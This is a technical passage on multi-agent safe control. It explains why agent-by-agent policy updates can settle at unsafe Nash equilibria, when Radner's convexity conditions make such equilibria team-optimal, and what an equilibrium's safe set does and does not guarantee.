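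Ties matter as well. Suppose that three agents each choose 0 or 1, and that the cost is 0 for the joint actions 101 and 010 and 1 for all the others. The agents start at 000, choose in a fixed order and switch whenever two actions are equally good. In two rounds they go through

000 → 100 → 110 → 111 → 011 → 001 → 000

and they can repeat this cycle forever at a cost of 1. None of these joint actions is an equilibrium, since in each of them some agent could bring the cost down to 0 alone, but that agent's turn never comes at the right moment. If the agents instead keep their present action in a tie, agent 1 stays at 0, agent 2 switches to reach 010, and the cost falls to 0.

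*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule in its proof. It adds that without the rule the policies may cycle, but their costs still converge to the cost of some equilibrium. The example with three agents shows that the claim about costs is not always true.

Ties are especially common with the safety value because all actions that keep the team safe forever score 0. Ties also occur in a state that already violates the requirement badly. If its margin is −5 and nothing later would be worse, every action has the same score. Li and Azizan assume a deterministic rule for breaking ties, such as keeping the present action. That rule is a better choice than always switching in a tie, which is also deterministic but may mean the policies never settle.

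### A version that reaches the optimum

Bertsekas also describes a form of policy iteration that does converge to the team optimum. It treats the artificial states as real ones, so a policy specifies what each agent would do after every possible choice by the agents before it, including choices those agents do not currently make.

Suppose the two robots start at "both right", with robot 2 turning right whatever robot 1 does. In the first round, robot 1 compares −0.81 for turning right with −2.43 for turning left, and keeps turning right. But robot 2 now also has to choose an action for the case in which robot 1 has turned left. Turning left is better there, so robot 2's new policy is to copy robot 1. The next evaluation therefore gives a value of 0 for the artificial state in which robot 1 has turned left. In the second round, robot 1 turns left because of this value, robot 2 follows, and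 the team is safe.

The ordinary update misses this because it records only what robot 2 does when robot 1 turns right. Recording robot 2's responses to robot 1's other actions as well takes a lot of computation. For ten agents with five actions each, each round requires comparing five actions in each of 2,441,406 states for every real state. That is about 12.2 million comparisons, more than the 9.8 million that a direct search through all joint actions would take. Bertsekas suggests using neural networks to approximate the values of the artificial states, but the guarantee of reaching the optimum applies only to the exact version.

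### Joint equilibrium search

Researchers used agent-by-agent updates for decentralised POMDPs, where each agent acts on its own observations, well before this work. In 2003, *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, by Nair, Tambe and colleagues, introduced Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). A central planner fixes the policies of all agents but one, finds the best complete policy for that agent, and moves on to the next. The search stops at a Nash equilibrium.

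Nair and colleagues tested JESP on a problem with two agents and two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other hides riches. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and they cannot tell each other what they heard. The team earns 20 if both open the door to the riches, loses 50 if both open the door to the tiger, loses 100 if they open different doors, and loses 2 if both listen. If one agent listens while the other opens a door, the team earns 9 if that door hides the riches and loses 101 if it hides the tiger. Whenever an agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door.

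With three steps, an agent chooses one of three actions for each of seven possible histories, so each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies and there are about 4.8 million joint policies. Nair and colleagues report that exhaustive search needed 4 million policy evaluations, while JESP needed 7,000, about as many as searching one agent's policies three times.

They also made JESP faster. Their first version tried all of an agent's policies, while a second used dynamic programming, which builds the best policy backwards from the last step. This requires probabilities for both the tiger's position and what the other agent has heard, because the other agent's next action depends on what it has heard. The running times below are in milliseconds on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

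| Steps | JESP trying every policy | JESP with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 317,800 | 0 |
| 4 | not run | 20 |
| 5 | not run | 110 |
| 6 | not run | 1,360 |
| 7 | not run | 30,030 |

JESP was fast, but it sometimes stopped at a worse policy in a second version of the problem, in which the team loses nothing if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. The best policy for two steps is then to open that door both times without listening, which earns 10 per step on average, or 20 in total. From some random starting policies, JESP stopped at −4, the value when both agents listen twice. This is an equilibrium because opening a door alone is too risky. Even after hearing the tiger behind one door, an agent whose partner only listens would lose 7.5 on average by opening the other, compared with 2 by listening again. Restarting from other random policies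 found the optimum of 20.

For the original rewards, Nair and colleagues report that JESP found the optimum for both two and three steps, with values of −4 and −6. The three-step value cannot be right if the published rewards are correct. The team gets −6 by listening three times. If each agent instead listens twice and then opens a door only when both sounds came from the same side, the team earns about 5.19. If only one agent did this while its partner kept listening, the value would still rise from −6 to −0.28, so listening three times is not even an equilibrium. The running times are a more informative comparison than the values.

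Later methods apply the same approach to much larger problems. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers teams for which only the initial state is uncertain, such as robots crossing a map with some unknown obstacles. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem without any further randomness, for which fast methods exist. The test problems have up to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. Each agent's starting policy comes from planning as if the others could see the full state, but the method still guarantees only an equilibrium.

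Exact methods have improved too. Koops (2025) replaces the exhaustive search with versions of A*, which explores the most promising options first. Earlier versions for teams could have a doubly exponential number of branches at each point of the search, and Koops reduces this number to a constant. One of the new algorithms computes upper bounds on the optimal value over long horizons. A designer who has found an equilibrium with a method like JESP can compare its value with such a bound to see the most the team could still gain.

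## When person-by-person optimality is enough

Li and Azizan's method can stop at an equilibrium that the agents could improve on by changing their policies together. This cannot happen in teams that meet the conditions the economist Roy Radner found in 1962, under which every person-by-person optimal policy is also team-optimal.

### Radner's theorem

Radner studied static teams, in which no agent's action affects what any agent observes. An outcome ω occurs at random. Each agent i receives an observation yᵢ, such as a sensor reading, and chooses an action uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The resulting cost is c(ω, u), and the team seeks the joint policy γ = (γ₁, …, γₙ) that minimizes the expected cost J(γ).

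The theorem requires a convex cost, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. (For an objective that the team maximizes, the matching requirement is concavity, where the line never passes above the graph.) Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give the conditions in a form that goes back to work by Krainak and colleagues in 1982. A joint policy γ* with finite expected cost is team-optimal if:

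1. the team is static, and each action can be any real number or vector;
2. c is convex and continuously differentiable in u for almost every ω, and J is bounded below;
3. γ* is stationary, meaning that E[ ∂c/∂uᵢ | yᵢ ] = 0 at γ* for every agent i;
4. ∂c/∂uᵢ × (γᵢ(yᵢ) − γᵢ*(yᵢ)), with the derivative at γ*, has a finite expectation for every agent i and every joint policy γ of finite cost.

Stationarity follows from person-by-person optimality when the derivatives exist. If the expected derivative were not zero after some observation, agent i could lower the cost by adjusting its action after that observation. The last condition is technical and weaker than the one in Radner's original version, local finiteness, which roughly requires the expected cost to stay finite under small changes of policy. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that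 local finiteness rules out some applications.

The proof is short. A smooth convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so for any other joint policy γ

c(ω, γ(y)) ≥ c(ω, γ*(y)) + Σᵢ ∂c/∂uᵢ × (γᵢ(yᵢ) − γᵢ*(yᵢ))

When we take expectations, every term in the sum vanishes, because agent i's change of action depends only on yᵢ and the derivative averages to zero for any given yᵢ. This leaves J(γ) ≥ J(γ*). We can add up the effects of the agents' separate changes because, on a tangent plane, the effect of a joint change is exactly that sum.

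For example, suppose two agents try to match an unknown quantity θ with the sum of their actions, at a cost of

(θ − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²

Let θ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent i observes yᵢ, which is θ plus independent noise of variance 1, and chooses uᵢ. If agent 2 plays u₂ = ay₂, stationarity for agent 1 requires 2u₁ = E[θ − u₂ | y₁] = (1 − a)y₁/2. Both agents can use the same factor a if 2a = (1 − a)/2, which gives a = 0.2. Because the cost is strictly convex, this equilibrium is the only optimum among all policies, linear or not, so there is no need to search more complicated ones.

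The argument also works if each action has to stay within an interval, as long as that interval does not depend on the other agents' choices. Each term in the sum is then at least zero instead of exactly zero. (A constraint that the agents share can break this step, as a later section explains.)

### Without convexity or smoothness

The example of two robots carrying a load towards an obstacle fails the convexity condition. If each robot chooses a probability of turning left, the expected safety value is a smooth function of the two probabilities. It is 0 if both robots certainly turn left and −0.81 if both certainly turn right. If the function were concave, its value would be at least −0.405 when both probabilities are one half, but it is about −1.42. Turning right together remains an unsafe equilibrium even when the robots can randomize.

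Smoothness matters just as much. Let one agent choose x and another choose y, with the cost

f(x, y) = 2|x − y| + |x + y − 2|

This function is convex and equals 2 at (0, 0). If the first agent moves alone to a small positive x, the first term rises by 2x and the second falls by x, so the cost rises. Moving to a negative x raises both terms. The same holds for the second agent, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium, even though the cost at (1, 1) is 0.

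The graph has a crease along the line x = y, where it has no tangent plane. At (0, 0), increasing either variable alone raises the cost at a rate of 1, but increasing both together lowers it at a rate of 2. If the graph were smooth there, increasing both would raise the cost at a rate of 2. Every point on the crease is an equilibrium, and the cost at these equilibria has no upper limit. At (100, 100), for example, it is 198.

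Squaring the two terms removes the crease:

2(x − y)² + (x + y − 2)²

An agent's best response is now (2 + z)/3, where z is the other agent's choice. Starting from (0, 0), the agents take turns choosing 2/3, 8/9, 26/27 and so on. Each choice is a third as far from 1 as the previous one, so the agents converge to the optimum at (1, 1).

### Safety margins have creases

The minimum of several concave safety margins is also concave, as Radner's theorem requires. But it has a kink wherever two margins tie for smallest.

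Suppose two robots walk side by side towards a kerb, carrying a beam parallel to it. The beam is four metres long, and each robot holds it one metre from the middle. The kerb is 5 cm higher than the underside of the beam. If the robots raise their grips by x and y centimetres, the ends of the beam rise by 1.5x − 0.5y and 1.5y − 0.5x. The lowest point of a straight beam is one of its ends, so the margin is

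h = min( 1.5x − 0.5y, 1.5y − 0.5x ) − 5

With no lifting, the margin is −5. If robot 1 alone lifts by 10 cm, its own end rises by 15 cm but the far end drops by 5 cm, and the margin falls to −10. Lowering its grip would also reduce the margin, by bringing its own end down. Neither robot can improve the margin alone, so the team is at an equilibrium and will hit the kerb, although lifting together by 10 cm would give a margin of +5. This happens even though each requirement is linear, the simplest case. If the robots held the beam by its ends, lifting alone would leave the lowest point unchanged, so robots that keep their current action in a tie would still not lift.

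The safety value has further kinks because it depends on the worst moment of the path. Even with a single smooth margin, an action that improves the margin at the third step may worsen it at the seventh, and the worst moment can switch from one step to the other.

An equilibrium can avoid the problem if one requirement at one moment has a strictly worse margin than all the others. If that margin and the dynamics are smooth, the objective is smooth at the equilibrium, and Radner's argument applies if the objective is also concave. But a team that keeps raising its worst margin tends to stop where another margin has become equally bad.

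A designer can also smooth the minimum of two margins h₁ and h₂ by replacing it with

−δ ln( exp(−h₁/δ) + exp(−h₂/δ) )

The smoothed margin is never above the true minimum and at most δ ln 2 below it. With δ = 0.1 cm, each robot's best response is to raise its grip about 0.055 cm above its partner's, and the beam clears the kerb after 93 turns. With δ = 1 cm, it takes only 11 turns, but the smoothed margin can be 0.7 cm too low. Smoothing makes the theorem apply here, but it requires either many updates or a less accurate objective.

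### Witsenhausen's problem

Static teams leave out most control problems, because an agent that moves a system usually changes what other agents see. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much difference this makes with a problem for two agents. The initial state x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The first agent sees x₀ exactly and changes the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is noise of variance 1, and subtracts u₂. The team pays

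k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. If the second agent also knew x₀, it could work out x₁ and cancel it, and the team's cost would be zero. Because it doesn't, it has to estimate x₁, and the first agent can make this easier by choosing states that are easy to tell apart.

Suppose the first agent scales the state, so that x₁ = αx₀. The second agent's best estimate is then a fixed multiple of its reading. Against such an estimate, the first agent's best response is again to scale the state. The two are therefore at an equilibrium whenever α satisfies

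k²(1 − α) = α / (1 + α²σ²)²

In the most studied case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, this equation has three solutions. The table compares them with two nonlinear policies for the first agent.

| What the first agent does to the state | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| scales it by 0.042 | 0.96 |
| scales it by 0.303 | 1.18 |
| scales it by 0.958 | 0.96 |
| moves it to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative | 0.40 |
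| moves it to roughly the nearest of seven levels | 0.17 |

The nonlinear policies work because the levels are far apart compared with the noise, so the second agent can tell which level the state is on and cancel it almost exactly. The agents have to change together, because if only the first switched to levels, the second would go on multiplying its reading by a fixed factor and the first would gain nothing. If the first agent starts by leaving the state alone and the two then take turns playing best responses, they settle at a cost of 0.96, more than five times that of the seven-level policy.

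The same numbers show that the problem is not convex in the policies. In one of the two equilibria with a cost of 0.96, the first agent uses the factor 0.042, and in the other it uses 0.958. In each, the second agent multiplies its reading by the same factor as the first. Averaging the two joint policies gives both agents a factor of 0.5 and raises the cost to 2.06. If the cost were convex, the averaged policy would have a cost of at most 0.96.

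The seven-level result comes from Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*. They derive two equations that any person-by-person optimal pair of policies must satisfy, and solve them numerically. Their solution has levels at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, with a cost of 0.1712. They calculate a lower cost, 0.16, for levels from an earlier search, so solving the equations did not find the best known policy. They attribute the inaccuracy to their numerical integration.

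Telsang and colleagues also state that the equations have a unique solution, which cannot be true in general because all three linear equilibria in the table satisfy them. One step of the proof shrinks a constant by rescaling the measure of distance, but rescaling affects both sides of the inequality equally. Their other route, increasing k, is more plausible, since a first agent that is penalized heavily for every change has little reason to signal.

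Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, establish exactly how large k has to be. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear pair is the unique optimum for every k. For larger σ, the threshold is

(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

When k is at or above the threshold, the unique optimum is linear, and below it every optimum is nonlinear. For σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so k = 0.2 is far below it. For σ = 1 it is about 1.57, so by Lu and Li's theorem some nonlinear pair does better than the best linear pair at k = 1, though perhaps only slightly. Telsang and colleagues treated this as a case where linear policies are optimal, because their solution and the best linear pair both had a cost of 0.4185. Their numerical method had found an equilibrium, but the person-by-person equations could not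 be used to tell that it was not the optimum.

Below the threshold, the optimal policies are also too complicated to write down in the usual forms. Lu and Li prove that the ratio x₁/x₀ has no limit as x₀ grows, which rules out any policy made of finitely many polynomial pieces, including every finite staircase. They also cite Mitter and Sahai's result that such staircases can outperform the best linear policy by an arbitrarily large factor. Since the best linear pair is an equilibrium, the cost of a person-by-person optimal policy can be arbitrarily many times higher than the team optimum.

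Longer chains of agents can have more local minima. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) adds a third agent, so the middle agent has to read one signal and send another with the same action. Even when the first two agents are restricted to linear policies, one case has three local minima. As the variance of the initial state increases, the lowest of the three changes abruptly at two points.

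### Convexity in dynamic teams

A team is dynamic if some agent's action affects what another observes. To apply Radner's theorem, a designer can often translate such a team into a static one with the same policies and expected costs. For Witsenhausen's problem, the translation replaces the second agent's reading with pure noise that no agent can influence, and compensates by multiplying the cost by exp(x₁y − x₁²/2). This factor is how many times more likely the reading y would be if the state were x₁ than under pure noise. After the multiplication, the cost is no longer convex. Yüksel and Saldi use this translation to prove that Witsenhausen's problem is not convex, which Witsenhausen had stated without proof.

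Some teams with partially nested information keep their original cost function when translated into static teams. Information is partially nested if, whenever one agent's action affects what another sees, the second agent also knows everything the first knew when it acted. The first agent then has no reason to signal, since the second already has its information. Yüksel and Saldi show that if such a team has a static translation and its cost is convex in the actions, the whole problem is convex. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that linear policies are optimal for these teams in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case.

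Nested information is not always necessary. Yüksel and Saldi describe a system in which two controllers both affect a third component that each can see, so they could use it to send messages. But that component does not enter the cost, and neither controller can learn anything from the other that would help it control its own part, so the optimal policies are linear.

What the agents know can also make a cost convex on average. In another of their examples, the cost is not convex in 10% of outcomes, but the agents cannot tell these outcomes apart from others in which it is strongly convex. They must choose the same actions for all of these outcomes, and the average cost over them is convex. For static teams, it is enough for the expected cost, conditional on everything the agents jointly observe, to be convex in their actions.

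An equilibrium can still be good when the problem fails the convexity test. If the first agent in Witsenhausen's problem is instead penalized for the size of the signal it sends, and the second has to estimate x₀, the problem is still not convex, but linear policies are optimal for information-theoretic reasons.

### Checking a control problem

Li and Azizan let every agent see the full state, which removes the problem of signalling and leaves the shape of the objective as the difficulty. A designer with full information can start by checking whether the dynamics are linear, the cost is convex and smooth, and each agent's range of actions is convex and independent of the others' choices.

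For systems in continuous time, Charalambous, Charalambous and Hadjicostis (2013), in *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems*, give a test based on the Hamiltonian

H = f(t, x, u) · ψ + ℓ(t, x, u)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, ℓ is the running cost, and ψ gives the marginal cost of each component of the state. If H is convex in the state and the actions together, and the cost of the final state is convex, the person-by-person conditions guarantee a team optimum. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (Charalambous and Ahmed, 2013) proves the corresponding result for systems with random disturbances.

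With linear dynamics, the first term of H is linear, so we only need to check the running cost. Several heaters that keep a room near a target temperature, with a quadratic cost for energy and discomfort, pass the tests. A car fails them because its forward motion depends on the cosine of its heading, which is neither convex nor concave. The tests also assume smooth costs that add up over time, so they do not cover the safety value.

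When formulas are not available, a designer can still use a simulator to show that a problem is not convex. The designer picks two joint plans, averages them and simulates all three. If the averaged plan costs more than the average of the two original plans' costs, the problem is not convex. Passing this test does not prove convexity, no matter how many pairs of plans are tried.

Problems with obstacles usually fail this comparison. If one path passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit it. Requiring agents to avoid each other causes the same problem. Suppose two vehicles on a road must stay at least 4 metres apart, and let the margin be |p₁ − p₂| − 4, where p₁ and p₂ are their positions. With the vehicles at 0 and 10 metres, the margin is 6 whichever of them is in front. Averaging the two arrangements puts both vehicles at 5 metres, with a margin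 of −4.

For two vehicles, the difficulty disappears once the designer decides which goes first, because the margin is then the linear function p₁ − p₂ − 4. But the vehicles can often change that order only together, and ten vehicles have 3,628,800 possible orders. Within each order, the team's margin is still the smallest of several gaps, so the creases remain.

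## What an equilibrium of a safety objective guarantees

Safety objectives rarely meet Radner's conditions, so a designer who uses Li and Azizan's method has to allow for an equilibrium that is not team-optimal. Evaluating the final joint policy still shows from which states it keeps the team safe, and the evaluation would be just as valid if the policy were not an equilibrium. The equilibrium property guarantees that no agent can improve the objective by changing only its own policy.

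### What evaluation proves and what equilibrium adds

A joint policy keeps the team safe from every starting state where the policy's safety value V is non-negative, whether or not the policy is good. For example, if every robot in a warehouse stands still, the team delivers nothing, but evaluating the policy proves that the team is safe from every state in which the robots are at rest and clear of one another.

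Evaluation is also much easier than optimization, because a fixed policy leaves nothing to choose. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use this for robot movements that converge to a target. They simulate the movement from a given state and record the smallest margin. The simulation can stop once the robot is so close to the target that nothing more can go wrong. In the simplest case, the distance to the target shrinks from d at least as fast as d × e^(−αt/2), so the robot is within η of the target after a time of

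(2/α) ln(d/η)

With α = 1 per second, d = 2 metres and η = 1 centimetre, this is 10.6 seconds. If the last centimetre is clear, a simulation of that length is enough to determine whether the movement is safe forever. A finite simulation is also enough in Li and Azizan's setting, because a path through finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat.

The equilibrium also guarantees that no agent can raise the safety value in any state by changing its policy alone. No agent can therefore add a state to the team's safe set on its own, even by giving up other states. Retraining one agent at a time is pointless, but retraining two together might help.

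Neither guarantee implies that the safe set is the largest one. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) defines the largest safe set as the union of all safe invariant sets, so it contains the safe set of every joint policy:

S(π) ⊆ S* ⊆ { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

The word "maximal" can obscure this. Vats and colleagues prove that their set is maximal, meaning that it is the largest set that one fixed policy keeps safe. Li and Azizan call the safe set of their final policy a "maximal identifiable" set. It contains the safe sets of all the joint policies that their method passed through, but some other joint policy may keep more states safe. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) more clearly distinguishes a policy's "feasible region" from the "optimal feasible region", which is the largest such region for any policy.

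The safe set may even be empty. Li and Azizan note that their method then only raises the safety value in every state.

The evaluation guarantee also depends on how the safety value discounts later margins. The value's sign is reliable under Li and Azizan's definition, but not under the more common version by Fisac and colleagues. Suppose the margin is 1 now and −0.05 at every later step. With g = 0.9, the common version gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.055, which is positive even though the next step violates the requirement. For similar reasons, *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* does not accept a learned, discounted value as a safety filter as it stands. To avoid this problem, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, gradually reduce the discounting to zero during training.

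### States that the safety value cannot tell apart

Li and Azizan distinguish three kinds of state:

- states inside the identified safe set, from which the final joint policy stays safe;
- states outside the largest safe set, from which no joint policy stays safe;
- states in between, from which some joint policy stays safe but the final one does not.

The safety value V of any joint policy is only a lower bound on the best attainable value V*. If V(x) is non-negative, the state x is in the identified set, and V*(x) must be non-negative too. If V(x) is negative, V*(x) can have either sign, so x may be beyond rescue or may be a state that a different joint policy could keep safe.

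If the two robots carrying a load towards an obstacle settle on "both right", the starting state has a safety value of −0.81, although two left turns would be safe. With a wider obstacle, two left turns would also lead to a margin of −1 forever, and no actions could keep the robots safe from the starting state. The state's value under "both right" would still be −0.81, and a robot that turned left alone would still lower it to −2.43. The agents' comparisons give the same results in both cases, so they would have to try two left turns together to find the difference.

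Proving that a state is beyond rescue requires an upper bound on V* or a set guaranteed to contain the largest safe set. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2013) gives a method for computing such outer sets for systems with polynomial dynamics and constraints. Each set comes from one convex optimization problem, and the sets converge to the largest safe set as the problems get larger. Any state outside one of these outer sets is beyond rescue. States inside the outer set but outside the identified set remain undecided.

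An outer set cannot replace the identified set in a controller. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) explains that outer approximations are not invariant, so a system that starts inside one may be unable to stay there. For example, the set of states from which a car can avoid a crash for half a second contains the largest safe set. But it also contains a car that is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, which hits the wall after 0.56 seconds even with full braking.

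*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compares a learned safe set with the largest one for a single vehicle. At a fixed speed of 5 metres per second, the learned set covered 98.18% of the safe points on a grid of 256 × 241 positions and headings. This comparison requires computing the largest safe set numerically, which So and colleagues consider practical only for systems with fewer than about five state variables. Teams soon exceed that limit. The result is also weak evidence about how much a team loses at a poor equilibrium, because a single vehicle has no partner to coordinate with.

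The states in between vary from run to run because the identified set depends on the initial joint policy and the order of updates. A designer can use this variation by combining runs. Suppose one run produces the joint policy π and another produces π′. If the team follows π inside S(π) and π′ everywhere else, it is safe from every state in either set. A team that starts in S(π) never leaves it. A team that starts elsewhere in S(π′) follows π′ safely, and if it enters S(π), it continues safely under π.

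Suppose one obstacle is safe to pass only on the left and its mirror image only on the right. "Always left" and "always right" are both equilibria. Each fails at one obstacle, but the combined policy passes both. Restarting the method from the combined policy cannot shrink the safe set and may enlarge it, because safety values never fall.

### The cost of treating undecided states as unsafe

In the states in between, as in those beyond rescue, Li and Azizan have the agents stop pursuing rewards and try to raise the safety value instead. They argue that safety comes first, and that they have no way to pursue rewards safely in these states or even to tell whether doing so is possible.

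This caution reduces performance. Inside the identified set, the agents may choose only joint actions that keep the team in the set. If the shortest route between two warehouse shelves passes through a state outside the set, the team has to take a detour, even if better-coordinated robots could use the route safely. If the route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 25, the team makes 40 trips in 1,000 steps instead of 100.

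Treating a state as unsafe also does not protect a team already in it. Robots that have settled on "both right" still turn right together when they start in front of the original obstacle. The restriction on joint actions prevents the team from entering such states from inside the identified set, but a disturbance or an unlucky starting position can still put it in one.

Li and Azizan say that raising the safety value in these states minimizes constraint violations, but the safety value is only a rough measure of harm. With g = 0.9, a violation three times as deep as another scores better if it happens at least 11 steps later. Because only the worst discounted moment counts, an agent that scrapes an obstacle once gets the same score as one that starts scraping it at the same moment and never stops.

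### A team stuck on a plateau

At the obstacle, a robot that switches alone makes matters worse. A team can also get stuck when switching alone makes no difference. A hypothetical plant with two tanks shows how this can happen, though Li and Azizan do not discuss such a case.

Each of two agents controls the valve of one tank. At every step, an open valve gives its tank a margin of +1 at the next step, and a closed valve gives it −1. The plant is safe only if both tanks are, so the joint margin is the smaller of the two:

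| | Agent 2 closes | Agent 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 closes | −1 | −1 |
| Agent 1 opens | −1 | +1 |

Suppose both agents keep their valves closed in every state. If only one agent opens its valve, the other tank still keeps the joint margin at −1. Neither agent can raise the safety value in any state by changing its policy alone, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Its safe set is empty, because every path violates the requirement from the next step on. If both agents opened their valves, the plant would stay safe forever from any state in which both tanks have a margin of +1. The agents' interests don't conflict, since both have the same objective and neither is penalized for opening its valve.

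Whether they escape depends on how they break ties. If they keep their current action in a tie, as Li and Azizan suggest, both agents in turn leave their valves closed, and the method stops after one round. Larger teams are even more likely to get stuck. Suppose ten agents each start with either "always open" or "always closed". Under this rule, they reach safety only if at most one of them starts with "always closed", as in 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Of the 1,014 combinations that are equilibria, only one is safe.

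The agents escape this equilibrium if each breaks ties in the joint score by picking the action that gives its own tank the higher margin. Agent 1 then opens its valve even though the joint margin stays at −1. Agent 2 opens its valve next, and the plant is safe in every state where safety is possible. Ten agents also need only one round under this rule. If they instead tossed a coin in every tie, starting with all valves closed and taking turns in a fixed order, they would need about 1,000 turns on average, or 100 rounds. Twenty agents would need about a million turns.

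Breaking ties this way cannot make the team less safe, because the agents still choose only among actions with the best joint score. But the policies may never settle if one agent's action affects another's margin. Two agents could keep undoing each other's gains while a third tank holds the joint margin down. A designer can prevent this by allowing a switch in a tie only if it raises the agent's own next margin and lowers no other agent's.

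The remedy works for two robots that hold a beam by its ends, because each can raise its own end without lowering the other. It does not help the two robots at the obstacle, because the joint score falls if only one of them turns left, so there is no tie to break. It also does not help when the agents share the only margin, such as the distance between two vehicles.

Economists have studied a similar problem in which effort lowers each person's payoff. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considers goods whose supply equals the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this to computer systems. Suppose two programmers each choose an effort x between 0 and 1, and the system works with probability 2m − m², where m is the smaller effort. Each programmer gains 1 if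 the system works and loses x through effort. Each does best by matching the other's effort, up to a maximum of 0.5. Any common effort from 0 to 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium, and reliability at equilibrium can be anywhere from 0 to 75%.

Varian shows that the programmers reach the best of these equilibria if they choose in turn and the first foresees the other's reply. The first programmer chooses 0.5, knowing that the other will match it. Agents in an agent-by-agent update do not look ahead in this way. If they did, agent 1 would open its valve. Bertsekas's version of policy iteration provides this foresight by recording a reply to every possible choice, but it requires exponential computation.

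Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) also use individual margins in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. They write the team's safety value as the worst of the agents' individual safety values and train each agent on its own value. An agent can then learn to fix its own margin even when another agent's margin is just as bad. Because the individual value replaces the joint score instead of only breaking ties, an agent receives no direct safety penalty for endangering only another agent.

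Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 8 agents and tested it with 512, and 99.5% of the agents stayed safe throughout. On average, two or three agents per run still violated their requirement, and a single violation makes the joint margin negative. In another test, three real drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. The learned policy succeeded in all 16 runs. A planner that optimized all the drones' movements together never succeeded, because its search got stuck in local minima. Optimizing agents together is therefore not enough if the search considers only small changes. These tests do not show how much the individual safety values contributed, since the methods also differ in other ways.

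### From equilibrium to safety

The inference "the system is in equilibrium, therefore it is safe" needs three premises:

1. No agent can raise the safety value by changing alone.
2. If no agent can raise it alone, the agents cannot raise it together.
3. If the agents cannot raise it together, the team is safe.

Li and Azizan's theorem establishes that no agent can raise the safety value alone, at least for the exact version of their method. The agents may still be able to raise it together. Radner's conditions rule this out, but it is possible for the robots that turn right together and for the agents that keep their valves closed.

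Even a team optimum may be unsafe. The car that is too close to the wall has only one driver, so coordination cannot fail, yet it crashes even with the best possible braking. V* is negative in such a state.

To establish safety, a designer has to evaluate the joint policy at the team's starting state x. If V(x) ≥ 0, the team stays safe whether or not the policy is an equilibrium, provided that the model is accurate and the agents follow the evaluated policy. An equilibrium guarantees neither condition, and it does not protect the team if several agents fail or deviate together.

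### Whether a suboptimal safe set can be trusted

An equilibrium's safe set can be trusted even if the equilibrium is not optimal. Every state in the set has a non-negative safety value under the equilibrium's joint policy, so the team can stay safe from there by following that policy. If the policy is suboptimal, the set may leave out states that a better policy would keep safe.

So and colleagues prove a stronger result for a large class of continuous-time systems. The undiscounted safety value of any policy, optimal or not, can serve as a safety filter for other policies. The filter lets the system follow a new policy, such as one that performs better, and changes that policy's actions only as much as needed to keep the system in the safe set. The filtered system stays safe when it starts in at least all the states from which the original policy was safe.

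A designer can also stop before the set reaches its full size. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes a sequence of growing sets that approaches the largest safe set from inside, and each one is already usable. Each round of Li and Azizan's method also gives a usable set, since states that are safe in one round remain safe in the next.

A larger set is not necessarily more trustworthy. So and colleagues discuss a vehicle that is near a wall and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. A rule that forbids any movement towards the wall gives a valid but very small safe set. Another rule might allow 1 metre per second of speed for every metre of distance. At 4 metres, this would allow 4 metres per second, but the vehicle would need 8 metres to stop. In the largest safe set, the stopping distance v²/2 never exceeds the distance to the wall. This set contains all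 of the first rule's set, but the second rule's set also includes states from which the vehicle cannot stop in time.

So and colleagues started from a suboptimal policy for a similar vehicle, then repeatedly evaluated the policy and used its filtered version as the next policy. After two rounds, the resulting safe set almost covered the largest safe set. They also tested the method on two simulated quadcopters that had to stay within communication range of each other while avoiding a faster obstacle. The filter chose the controls for both together. Within two rounds, the share of sampled states from which the pair became unsafe fell to nearly zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. However, these safe sets came from neural networks, and So and colleagues stress that such a set has no guarantee until it is verified, and that errors in the model can make the filter unsafe.

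## Shared constraints and generalized Nash equilibrium

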